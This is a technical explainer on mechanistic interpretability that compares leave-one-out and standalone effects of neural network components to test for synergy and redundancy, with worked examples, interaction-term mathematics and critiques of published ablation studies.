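# Testing for synergy and redundancy between neural network components with leave-one-out and standalone effects

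## The two measurements and what they are meant to reveal

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by identifying the internal parts responsible. Its basic experiment is an intervention, in which researchers change the output of one part, run the network again and record how the behaviour changes. They can remove the part from a network that performs the task, or supply it to a run in which the task fails. Both results seem to measure how much the part matters, but they often disagree badly. Removing a part may change almost nothing even though supplying it alone restores most of the behaviour, or removal may ruin the behaviour even though supplying the part alone has no effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes one component of the language model GPT-2 small whose effect is almost nine times as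 large when it is supplied as when it is removed.

If a component has a large effect when supplied alone but little effect when removed, other components can substitute for it, which is redundancy. If removing it has a large effect but supplying it alone does little, it depends on other components to have its effect, which is synergy. Comparing the two measurements therefore tests for dependence between components, takes little compute, and doesn't require guessing in advance which other components are involved.

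### Components, ablation and patching

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and then revises that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions, uses them to combine information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream, which researchers usually call "writing" to it. The MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers and contain the individual neurons, also add their outputs to the residual stream, but they work on one position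 at a time. A matrix then converts the final sum into one number for each token in the vocabulary, called its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

A head's output is a separate term in a sum, so a researcher can replace that term with another vector and leave the rest of the network alone. A component is any part a researcher can intervene on separately in this way, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the activations that represents a feature.

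Ablation overwrites a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many inputs. Activation patching overwrites it with the same component's output on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and measures the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so patching detects components that handle the landmark, whereas ablation would also disturb whatever else a component does. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from statistics, where mediation analysis separates the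 part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. In the paper's study of gender bias, the intermediate variables are heads and neurons.

Both interventions require a behaviour score. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises both logits equally leaves the score unchanged, so the score measures the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" separately from its general tendency to predict a name.

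### One function, two effects

Let N be the full set of components under study and S any subset of it. The value function v(S) is the behaviour score when the components in S keep their original activations and the other studied components are replaced. At the extremes, v(N) is the score with nothing replaced and v(∅) the score with everything in N replaced. For a component i,

standalone effect = v({i}) − v(∅)

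leave-one-out effect = v(N) − v(N without i)

The standalone and leave-one-out effects are both marginal contributions, v(S with i) − v(S). S is empty for the standalone effect and contains every other component for the leave-one-out effect. S can also be any set in between, as when Vig and colleagues built up a set of heads greedily, adding at each step the head with the largest marginal contribution. Only the first step of that procedure measured standalone effects.

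Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, use a function of this kind, F(C), which is the average logit difference when they ablate everything outside a chosen set C. Other papers index the function by the components they remove. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), the effect of a head h is v(∅) − v({h}), where v(∅) stands for the intact model. This is a leave-one-out effect, although the formula looks like a standalone effect with its sign reversed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also index by the components they replace. Anyone who carries a formula from one paper to another first has to check whether the set contains the components that were kept or the ones that were removed or replaced.

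Two components, A and B, and a score that runs from 0 (failure) to 1 (success) are enough to show the pure cases. Suppose that either component can do the job, an OR relation:

| Components that keep their activations | v(S) under OR |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |

The standalone effect of A is 1 − 0 = 1. Its leave-one-out effect is v({A, B}) − v({B}) = 1 − 1 = 0, because B is still there. Now suppose that the job needs both, an AND relation:

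| Components that keep their activations | v(S) under AND |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |

Here the standalone effect of A is 0 and its leave-one-out effect is 1. The numbers for B are the same in both tables.

The standalone effect tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and the leave-one-out effect tests whether it is necessary. Each component is sufficient but not necessary under OR, and necessary but not sufficient under AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a case called an ADDER gate, in which the contributions simply sum. If A and B each contribute 0.5 to the score, both effects of A equal 0.5 and the comparison detects no dependence. In practice, a component usually restores some fraction of the behaviour on its own and removing it loses a different fraction, so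 one looks at the difference between the two effects, called the gap.

### Noising and denoising

Patching measures the two effects using a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and puts in one component's clean activation. The standalone effect is the change in score from the unpatched corrupted run. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and puts in one component's corrupted activation. The leave-one-out effect is the drop in score from the unpatched clean run. Comparing the two effects for one component takes four scores, one from each unpatched run and one from each patched run.

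Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising and denoising as mirror images, and their argument follows the tables above. In an AND circuit, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. In an OR circuit, denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour, but noising A does no harm because B is still clean. Testing a network in only one direction will therefore miss one kind of structure. In Chen and colleagues' formal account, noising recovers complete AND gates but only part of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Most methods for finding circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour) use noising, so on this analysis they tend to overlook redundant parts. A greedy method, which prunes connections one at a time without restoring them, still finds one branch of an OR gate, because the behaviour depends on B once A is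 gone. A method that scores every connection by a gradient estimate in the intact model misses both branches.

The definition of v(S) leaves open what happens to components downstream of a patch. They receive altered input and recompute their outputs unless the researcher freezes them. In most noising experiments, a component that "keeps its original activation" therefore just runs without being overwritten, so a later head can compensate when an earlier one is overwritten. In a denoising experiment, by contrast, the supplied component has a saved value, computed when everything before it was clean.

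A component late in the network may have a large standalone effect because its activation already contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Under noising, the head, the neuron and the word embeddings all prove necessary. Under denoising, the neuron alone is sufficient, because its saved activation already reflects both words. Restoring the head's output alone is not sufficient, because "Peace" is still missing. If the researcher instead ablated everything except the neuron and let it compute from what was left, it would have nothing to combine, and its standalone effect would be zero.

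The same choice determines how a dormant backup appears, that is, a component that contributes nothing until another one fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Removing either one changes nothing, and neither does supplying the backup's saved activation if it wrote nothing in the clean run. Zero on both measurements is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part. The redundancy will show up, if at all, in the measurements of the component it backs up.

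For a single patch, Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat "the others" as the component's bypass, which is every route from the input to the output that goes around it. Every component in a transformer has a bypass because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past each layer. Comparing noising with denoising therefore shows dependence between a component and the rest of the computation as a whole, but not which other components are involved.

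### Two meanings of "leave one out"

Researchers use "leave one out" for two experiments that differ in what N is. In one, they remove a single component from the intact network. Here v(N) is the unaltered model's score on the clean prompt, and v(∅) is the score with every component replaced. In a patching experiment, v(∅) is the score of the corrupted run.

In the other setup, researchers supply a chosen set of components jointly, then drop one member of the set. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes joint patches that overwrite the outputs of selected heads in a target prompt with the same heads' outputs from a donor prompt, while all other heads and all MLP layers run unmodified. Here v(N) is the score of the target run with the whole set supplied, which may be well below the intact model's score. The baseline v(∅) is the score of the target run with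 no patch.

The two experiments can give opposite answers about the same component. Suppose a researcher studying the OR pair finds A but overlooks B, and chooses a set containing A and an irrelevant component C. Supplying both A and C to a corrupted run gives a score of 1, while supplying only C gives 0 because B is missing. The leave-one-out effect of A is therefore 1, equal to its standalone effect, which hides the redundancy. In the intact network, removing A would have no effect because B would still produce the behaviour. With an AND pair, overlooking B causes the opposite error. The set never produces the behaviour, so removing A from it has no effect, even though removing A from the intact network would.

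Wang and colleagues use this dependence on the set to test whether a circuit has superfluous components. Before removing a component from the circuit, they may remove another group of components, K, often the other heads with the same function. If K contains the component's substitutes, the component's own effect becomes visible.

A comparison of the two effects is therefore sound only if both use the same N and replace activations in the same way. Many published pairs of experiments do not meet this condition and were not meant to. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) separately examines the predicted benefit of restoring one head and how much behaviour degrades as more heads are removed. Its restoration score approximates the effect of putting a clean average into a corrupted prompt, while its removal experiment sets whole groups of heads to zero on clean prompts. Subtracting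 one result from the other would therefore reflect differences in group size and replacement value as well as dependence between heads.

### The IOI task

The standard case is indirect object identification, or IOI, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, performs it, and they sorted 26 of the heads into seven groups by role. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred. Induction heads produce the same signal indirectly, using information about the first "John" that previous-token heads copy onto the word after it. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name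 movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Backup name movers normally don't do this, but they start to when the name movers are ablated. Negative name movers write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score. The roles alone suggest an OR relation between name movers and their backups, and an AND relation between name movers and the heads that direct their attention. The negative heads fit neither table, since supplying one of them should make the behaviour worse.

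## What the gap between the two effects measures

In the AND example, A and B each have a standalone effect of 0, yet together they raise the score by 1. That 1 belongs to the pair, because neither component produces any of it alone. In the OR example the standalone effects add up to 2, but the pair raises the score by only 1, so the pair's own share is −1. To find this share for any components 1 and 2, take their joint effect and subtract both standalone effects. With v(12) short for v({1, 2}), this gives

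[v(12) − v(∅)] − [v(1) − v(∅)] − [v(2) − v(∅)] = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

The result is the interaction term of the pair. It is zero when the contributions simply sum.

If N contains only two components, the gap equals this term. The leave-one-out effect of component 1 is v(12) − v(2), its standalone effect is v(1) − v(∅), and their difference is the expression above. Component 2 gives the same expression, so both components have the same gap. With more components, the gap is a sum of several interaction terms that may differ in sign, which is the main reason a gap is hard to interpret.

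### Interaction terms for larger sets

The joint effect of three components contains their standalone effects and the interaction terms of the three pairs. The three-way interaction term is what remains after subtracting all of these:

a(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

The signs alternate with the number of components left out. For a set S of any size,

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

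where |S| is the number of components in S. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule, which corrects at each size for what the smaller sets have already contributed. For a single component, a(i) = v(i) − v(∅), the standalone effect. For the empty set, a(∅) = v(∅).

Adding the terms back up recovers every score:

v(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

Computing the terms from the scores is called Möbius inversion. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software library for computing interactions, notes that no other set of terms recovers all the scores in this way.

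The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can earn together. In that field, v(S) is the worth of a coalition and a(S) is its dividend. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Grabisch and Roubens credit the dividend to a 1963 bargaining model by John Harsanyi. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris made the case for interaction terms in interpretability in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, a post written mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They point out that measuring components only one at a time amounts to assuming that all the interaction terms are zero. In their version, worked out in *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), they replace a removed input with values drawn from a distribution and average the score over the draws.

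### The gap formula

By the recovery formula, v(N) is the sum of the terms of all subsets of N, and v(N without i) is the sum of the terms of all subsets that lack i. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the subsets that contain i:

leave-one-out effect of i = Σ a(T), summed over all T that contain i.

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, prove a general identity of which this is the single-player case. One of the sets in the sum is {i} itself, and its term is the standalone effect. Subtracting that term gives the gap:

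gap of i = Σ a(T), summed over all T that contain i and at least one other component.

The derivation assumes nothing about the network. It does need both effects to come from the same function v.

The same argument applies to any context between the two extremes. When the components in a set C are present, the contribution of i differs from its standalone effect by the sum of the interaction terms that link i to members of C. Gong and colleagues prove that removing a set of heads likewise changes the effect of ablating another head by the sum of all interaction terms linking it to that set. They define these terms by removing heads rather than adding them, so the term for a pair has the opposite sign.

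The number of terms in a gap grows very quickly. If N is the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each head belongs to about 10^43 sets of two or more heads. The gap gives the sum of all their terms from four scores, because it treats everything other than i as a single component. Calling that combined component R, the gap is

v(N) − v(i) − v(R) + v(∅),

which is the interaction term of the pair i and R. Vaidvanathan and colleagues reach the same four-score expression through mediation analysis, as the interaction between a component and its bypass.

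Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so any interaction must come from how the rest of the network processes the sum. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the contributions of the component and its bypass to the score are additive, as they are when the score is a linear function of the residual stream. They found many such cases in transformers built by Tracr, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into network weights and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, every gap they measured was below 0.00001 in size. In GPT-2 small, the gaps are not zero, and they differ by role. On the IOI task, the average gap is negative for a name mover (head 9 in layer 9) and positive for an S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8). These signs match the OR and AND relations that the heads' roles suggest.

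### A worked example with three components

Suppose a researcher measures the score for every subset of three components and computes the interaction terms:

| Components that keep their activations | v(S) | Interaction term a(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
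| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The term for components 1 and 2 is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.15. The three-way term is 0.80 − (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.30) + (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15. All the terms together add up to 0.80, the full score. The effects of each component follow from the same eight scores:

| Component | Standalone effect | Leave-one-out effect | Gap | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
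| 2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.80 |

For component 1, the leave-one-out effect is v(123) − v(23) = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the gap is 0.40. The interaction terms in the formula also sum to 0.40: 0.15 with component 2, 0.10 with component 3 and 0.15 with both.

The three components together raise the score by 0.80, but the standalone effects sum to 0.30 and the leave-one-out effects to 1.45. The standalone effects omit the interaction terms, which total 0.50. The leave-one-out effects count each interaction term once for every component in it, because removing any one of those components eliminates the term. The pair terms, which total 0.35, are therefore counted twice and the three-way term of 0.15 three times, which gives 0.30 + 2 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.45.

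Each leave-one-out effect still correctly measures what the network loses without that component, but it isn't the component's share of the behaviour. If it were, component 2 would account for 69% of the behaviour and the three components together for 181%. The gaps sum to 1.15 although the interactions total only 0.50, so adding gaps across components doesn't give the total amount of synergy either. Under redundancy, the leave-one-out effects sum to less than the joint effect and the standalone effects sum to more. In the OR example, the standalone effects sum to 2 and the leave-one-out effects to 0, while the joint effect is 1.

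### Shapley values

The Shapley values in the last column, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, do add up to the total. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution when it joins, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time. Component 1 joins first in two of the six orders, contributing 0.10 each time, and last in two others, contributing 0.50 each time. In the remaining two orders it joins second, contributing 0.25 after component 2 and 0.20 after component 3. The average is 0.275.

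The same number can be calculated more quickly from the interaction terms, because the Shapley value splits each term equally among the components in it. Component 1's value is therefore 0.10 + (0.15 + 0.10)/2 + 0.15/3 = 0.275. Since every term is split once, the values sum to the joint effect, v(N) − v(∅). Grabisch and Roubens restate a classic theorem that only the Shapley value combines this property with three others: it is linear in the scores, it does not depend on how the components are labelled, and it gives a component that always adds the same amount exactly that amount.

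The three measures can also be placed on one curve. Suppose each of the other components is present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expected contribution of component 1 is then

0.10 + 0.25t + 0.15t²

The formula gives the standalone effect, 0.10, at t = 0, where no other component is present, and the leave-one-out effect, 0.50, at t = 1, where all the others are. The gap is the difference between these two values. The Shapley value is the average height of the curve from t = 0 to t = 1, as Grabisch and colleagues show for any number of players. The coefficients group component 1's interaction terms by the number of components involved: 0.25 is the sum of its two pair terms, and 0.15 is its three-way term. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states this identity in general form.

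A Shapley value can't replace the gap as a test for dependence. A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 under both AND and OR, even though the gap is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Grabisch and Roubens study interaction because of this limitation. The Shapley value measures what a player adds on average, but it doesn't explain why that value is large. Shapley values also take far more computation. Measuring both effects for all 144 heads takes 290 scores, two shared by all the heads and two for each head. Exact Shapley values require the scores of all 2^144 subsets.

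### Why a zero gap does not prove independence

If the gap is measured exactly and is not zero, at least one interaction term is non-zero. Interaction terms can cancel each other, so a gap of zero shows only that they add up to zero.

In a majority vote among three components, the score is 1 if at least two of them keep their activations and 0 otherwise. One component alone is not a majority, so every standalone effect is 0. Removing one component from the full set leaves two, which is still a majority, so every leave-one-out effect is also 0. All three components look irrelevant on both measurements, even though together they produce the entire behaviour.

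Each pair has an interaction term of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and the three-way term is 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) + (0 + 0 + 0) − 0 = −2. Every component belongs to two pairs and to the set of three, so the gap between its two effects is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If each of the other two components is present independently with probability t, the component's expected contribution is 2t − 2t². This is 0 at t = 0 and t = 1, and it peaks at 0.5 when t = 0.5, where the chance that exactly one of the others is present is highest. Each component's Shapley value is 1/3 because it also takes into account the contexts with exactly one other component present, which the two effects skip.

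The majority vote also shows that whether a pair is synergistic or redundant can depend on which other components are present. When component 3 is absent, a majority needs both components 1 and 2 (an AND relation), and their interaction is v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = +1. When component 3 is present, either one is enough to complete a majority (an OR relation), and their interaction is v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = −1.

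For this reason, Grabisch and Roubens argue that a measure of interaction must consider how a pair behaves both alone and when it joins other players. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes the standard indices as weighted averages over these contexts. For a pair in the majority vote, the averages based on the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0, so averaging again hides the interaction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* keeps two numbers per pair, the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context, which would both be 1 here.

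That paper's main example is a case where the gap detects an interaction that a search through pairs misses. The output is the parity of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows only two of the bits can only guess the output. If the score is the reduction in expected squared error, it stays at 0 until all three bits are known and then rises to 1/2. Every pair therefore has an interaction term of 0, and the three-way term is 1/2. Each bit has a gap of 1/2 because the gap includes interaction terms for groups of every size.

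A gap of zero is better evidence of independence when there is reason to expect all the interaction terms to have the same sign, because then they can't cancel. In the IOI circuit, both signs are likely, since a name mover should have positive terms with the S-inhibition heads and negative terms with its backups. Its gap measures the balance between them, so the gap can be negative even if the name mover depends strongly on the S-inhibition heads, and a gap near zero could mean that the positive and negative terms happen to cancel.

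MacLeod and colleagues give the same warning about a check on a group of components that requires less compute. A researcher ablates several previous-token heads together and compares the change with the sum of the changes from ablating each one separately. If the two are equal, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel. If they differ, at least some of the heads interact, but the result doesn't show which ones.

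### Components that harm the behaviour

So far the components have helped the behaviour or had no effect. A component that lowers the score when supplied alone has a negative standalone effect, and the sign of its gap then needs a different reading. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Standalone effect | Leave-one-out effect | Gap | What the other components do |
|---|---|---|---|
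| +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.20 | strengthen its help |
| +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 | weaken its help |
| −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 | soften its harm |
| −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 | worsen its harm |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 | turn harm into help |

Three of the rows have a gap of +0.20, but only the first shows a component that helps more because it works with others. The component in the third row does harm in both conditions, though less when the others are present (−0.10 rather than −0.30). The gap is therefore positive, but calling it synergy would wrongly suggest that the components cooperate.

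Redundancy can also produce a positive gap. Suppose the score is 1 when two harmful components are both replaced, and 0 otherwise. Each has a standalone effect of −1, because supplying it alone lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, because the other component still keeps the score at 0. The gap is +1, as in the AND example, although the two components are substitutes.

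In these cases, the gap multiplied by the sign of the standalone effect is positive when the other components amplify the effect, whether it is help or harm, and negative when they weaken it. This rule fails when the two effects have opposite signs, as in the last row, because the other components then reverse the direction of the effect, and both effects have to be reported. When the standalone effect is zero, the gap equals the leave-one-out effect, whose sign shows whether the component helps or harms once the others are present.

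The negative name movers are the obvious candidates for this treatment in the IOI circuit, but heads outside the circuit can also be harmful. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on a different prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68 on average. When they replaced only the circuit's 26 heads, it fell by about 4.7. With the circuit disabled, leaving the other 118 heads intact therefore makes the logit difference about 1 point lower than replacing them too, so as a group they have a negative standalone effect.

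*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) labels features using these distinctions. It studies the input features of models for tabular data, such as a patient's age, rather than the internal components of a network, but it uses the same four scores. A feature is "amplified" if its effect is larger in context than alone, and "reversed" if the two effects have opposite signs. A feature whose effect is weaker in context is "redundant" if the other features provide the same effect, and "gated" if they suppress its effect without replacing it.

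The gap can't distinguish redundancy from suppression. It is −1 under OR, where the components are redundant. It is also −1 if a component i raises the score from 0 to 1 when supplied alone, but the other components score 0 without it and suppress it completely when present, so that v(N) is also 0. The two cases differ in the effect of the remaining components, v(N without i) − v(∅), which is 1 under OR and 0 under suppression. Oh calls a feature redundant if the others reproduce at least half of the effect it loses when they are present. On models fitted to synthetic functions with known structure, this rule identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. A classification based only on a feature's own effect and the interaction value identified none of either.

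A negative gap on a helpful component is evidence of redundancy only if the remaining components also achieve a good part of the behaviour without it. Checking this needs no further runs, because v(N without i) and v(∅) are already among the four scores used to calculate the gap.

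## Reading super-additive results: supplying versus removing components

Many studies never compute the gap. Instead, they measure the effect of each component in a pair separately and of both together. The joint effect is super-additive if it is larger than the sum of the separate effects, and sub-additive if it is smaller. When researchers supply components, a super-additive effect indicates synergy and a sub-additive effect indicates redundancy. When they remove components, as most studies do, these meanings are reversed.

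### Why the sign reverses

Define the damage from removing a set A as the resulting loss of score:

D(A) = v(N) − v(N without A)

Take components 1 and 2, and let C be all the other components in N. Removing component 1 leaves C and 2, removing component 2 leaves C and 1, and removing both leaves C. Write v(C12) for the full score v(N), and v(C1) and v(C2) for the scores with one of the pair missing. The joint damage minus the two separate damages is then

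D(12) − D(1) − D(2)

= [v(C12) − v(C)] − [v(C12) − v(C2)] − [v(C12) − v(C1)]

= −[v(C12) − v(C1) − v(C2) + v(C)]

The last bracket is the pair's interaction when every other component is present, so the excess damage from removing both is minus that interaction. For supplying, the excess equals the pair's interaction when every other component is absent, with no change of sign.

For example, in an OR pair, the whole loss appears only when both components are removed, whereas in an AND pair, removing either one causes all of it.

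| Intervention | Relation | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying | AND (synergy) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | super-additive |
| Supplying | OR (redundancy) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | sub-additive |
| Removing | AND (synergy) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | sub-additive |
| Removing | OR (redundancy) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 | super-additive |

Supplying an OR pair and removing an AND pair give the same three numbers, 1, 1 and 1. Someone who sees only the numbers can't tell which relation produced them.

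With more than two components, supplying and removing also test the pair in different contexts, so the two results need not be opposites. In the majority vote, components 1 and 2 each have an effect of 0 separately and an effect of 1 together, whether researchers supply or remove them, so both results are super-additive. Supplying the pair correctly shows that it is synergistic when component 3 is absent, and removing it correctly shows that it is redundant when component 3 is present.

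For a larger group G, the joint damage counts every interaction term that involves the group once. The sum of the separate damages counts a term once for each member of G in it. Hence

D(G) − Σ D(i) = −Σ (m − 1) a(T), summed over all sets T that contain m ≥ 2 members of G.

Terms that include more members of the group get more weight. Applying inclusion-exclusion to the damages of three components gives a three-way term with the same sign as the three-way interaction in the intact context. Only terms for even numbers of components change sign.

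### Two senses of "redundant"

Researchers use "redundant" for two relations. In the replacement sense, two components are redundant if either can perform the function when the other is missing. In the overlap sense, they are redundant if removing either one destroys much of the same behaviour, so that removing both does little more damage than removing one.

Two parallel bridges over a river are redundant in the replacement sense, because traffic can use one if the other is closed. Two bridges in succession on a single road are both needed, and they are redundant only in the overlap sense, because closing either one blocks the road and closing the other as well has no further effect.

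Super-additive damage is evidence that two components can replace each other, in which case deleting one to simplify the network does little harm. Sub-additive damage is evidence that only the damage from deleting them overlaps, in which case deleting one may do nearly as much harm as deleting both.

The confusion may come from experiments that supply components, where the two senses coincide. If adding B after A gains little, and B achieves a lot alone, then A already provides what B would have provided. The same reasoning fails for removals, because removing B after A can also have little further effect when B is useless without A.

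### Sub-additive damage read as redundancy

The largest of the conflicting results comes from biology. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations into a large set of directions. Kendiukhov chose eight triplets of features with the same or related biological annotations, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, then set them to zero individually, in pairs and all together, using 200 cells per condition, and measured how features at layer 17 changed.

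Of the 5,000 cases with at least one significant effect, 94.1% were sub-additive, 5.8% were additive and 0.14% (seven cases) were super-additive. For triplets from a single pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 of the summed single effects, compared with about 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed, that there is almost no synergy, and that the model has no logic gates requiring several pathway features at once.

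Such gates would produce sub-additive damage. If a feature at layer 17 needed all three earlier features, removing any one would switch it off, so the joint damage would be a third of the sum of the individual damages. A weaker dependence gives a higher ratio. In the worked example with three components, every interaction term is positive, but the joint damage is 0.80 and the individual damages sum to 1.45, a ratio of 0.55. The ratios for its pairs are between 0.71 and 0.74. A purely synergistic set can therefore closely reproduce both Geneformer figures, including the drop from pairs to triplets.

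The design also makes overlap likely, because an early feature may act through a later one. If the early feature has already been zeroed, zeroing the later one as well removes little more. This would explain why removing a third feature after the other two added almost nothing in most triplets.

The data therefore support redundancy in the sense of overlap, but not in the sense of replacement. The scarcity of super-additive cases is evidence against replacement, because removing interchangeable features should do little damage one at a time and much more together. This evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because the study's formula favours sub-additive results. It divides the absolute joint effect by the sum of the absolute single effects. If one removal raises a target by 1, another lowers it by 1 and the two together leave it unchanged, the effects are exactly additive but the ratio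 is 0. Kendiukhov also suggests that each feature independently captures a sufficient representation of its pathway's contribution. Testing sufficiency requires a run in which one feature works without the others, which the study does not include.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) gives the reasoning behind this use of "redundant". Rai and Ganguly trained a small transformer to recognise jets (sprays of particles in a collider) that come from top quarks. They identified six important attention heads, zeroed them singly and in all 15 pairs, and measured the drop in the logit difference between "top" and background. Where the joint drop was smaller than the sum of the two single drops, they inferred redundancy, reasoning that when one head is zeroed the other partially compensates. But such compensation pushes the joint drop above the sum,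 because it makes the single drops small and stops when both heads are zeroed.

The paper's strongest cases are the four pairs of heads within the same layer. Its table gives only the sum of the two single drops for each pair, but because the pairs share heads, subtraction recovers the single values. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0.

| Pair | First head alone | Second head alone | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
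| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L0H1 and L1H3 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.57 |

In all four same-layer pairs, the joint drop equals the smaller single drop. Removing L0H1 lowers the score by 1.51, so removing L0H2 as well would have to restore half of that drop. Neither sense of redundancy predicts this. If the two heads were links in a chain, the joint drop would be at least as large as the larger single drop, and if they could replace each other, it would exceed the sum of the single drops. A floor on the score can't explain it either, because the score falls by 2.57 in the last row. The results are what one would expect if the code had masked only one head per layer. The paper reports no such fault, and the table alone can't establish it, but these four pairs need to be rerun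 before they can support any conclusion.

The paper also reports that the heads in these pairs have similar average outputs, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.95. Such heads might be able to replace each other, but their contributions might just as easily add up.

The eleven pairs from different layers are easier to interpret, and most are close to additive. In the four that include L0H1, the joint drop is about 15% smaller than the sum of the individual drops. The paper's patching experiments show that L0H1 strongly influences the later heads in those pairs. Heads acting in a chain produce this kind of modest overlap, and there is no sign that one head takes over when the other is removed.

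Rai and Ganguly also ran the reverse experiment, masking all the heads and then restoring the six one at a time. They measured classification accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only L0H1 restored, the model's AUC was 0.868. Restoring L0H2 fourth raised it only from 0.905 to 0.909. This would fit replacement, but L0H2 never ran without L0H1, so its standalone effect is unknown.

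The definitions in a third study, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, also use the reversed labels. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) removed attention heads and a set of influential MLP neurons from six medical language models, and used as their score the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. They define synergy as the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, and they read positive values as coupling and negative values as redundancy.

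Their one large effect is in a model called AlphaMed-8B. Removing the heads caused damage of 5.56, removing the neurons caused 2.07 and removing both caused 5.82, which is 1.81 less than the sum. Once the heads were gone, removing the neurons added only 0.27. The neurons contributed far more when the heads were present, as they would if they processed information that the heads deliver. By the proof above, this is coupling, the opposite of the paper's label, although the damage from the two removals does overlap. Shreyas and colleagues warn that this is a single unreplicated measurement, and they don't interpret the smaller differences in the other five models.

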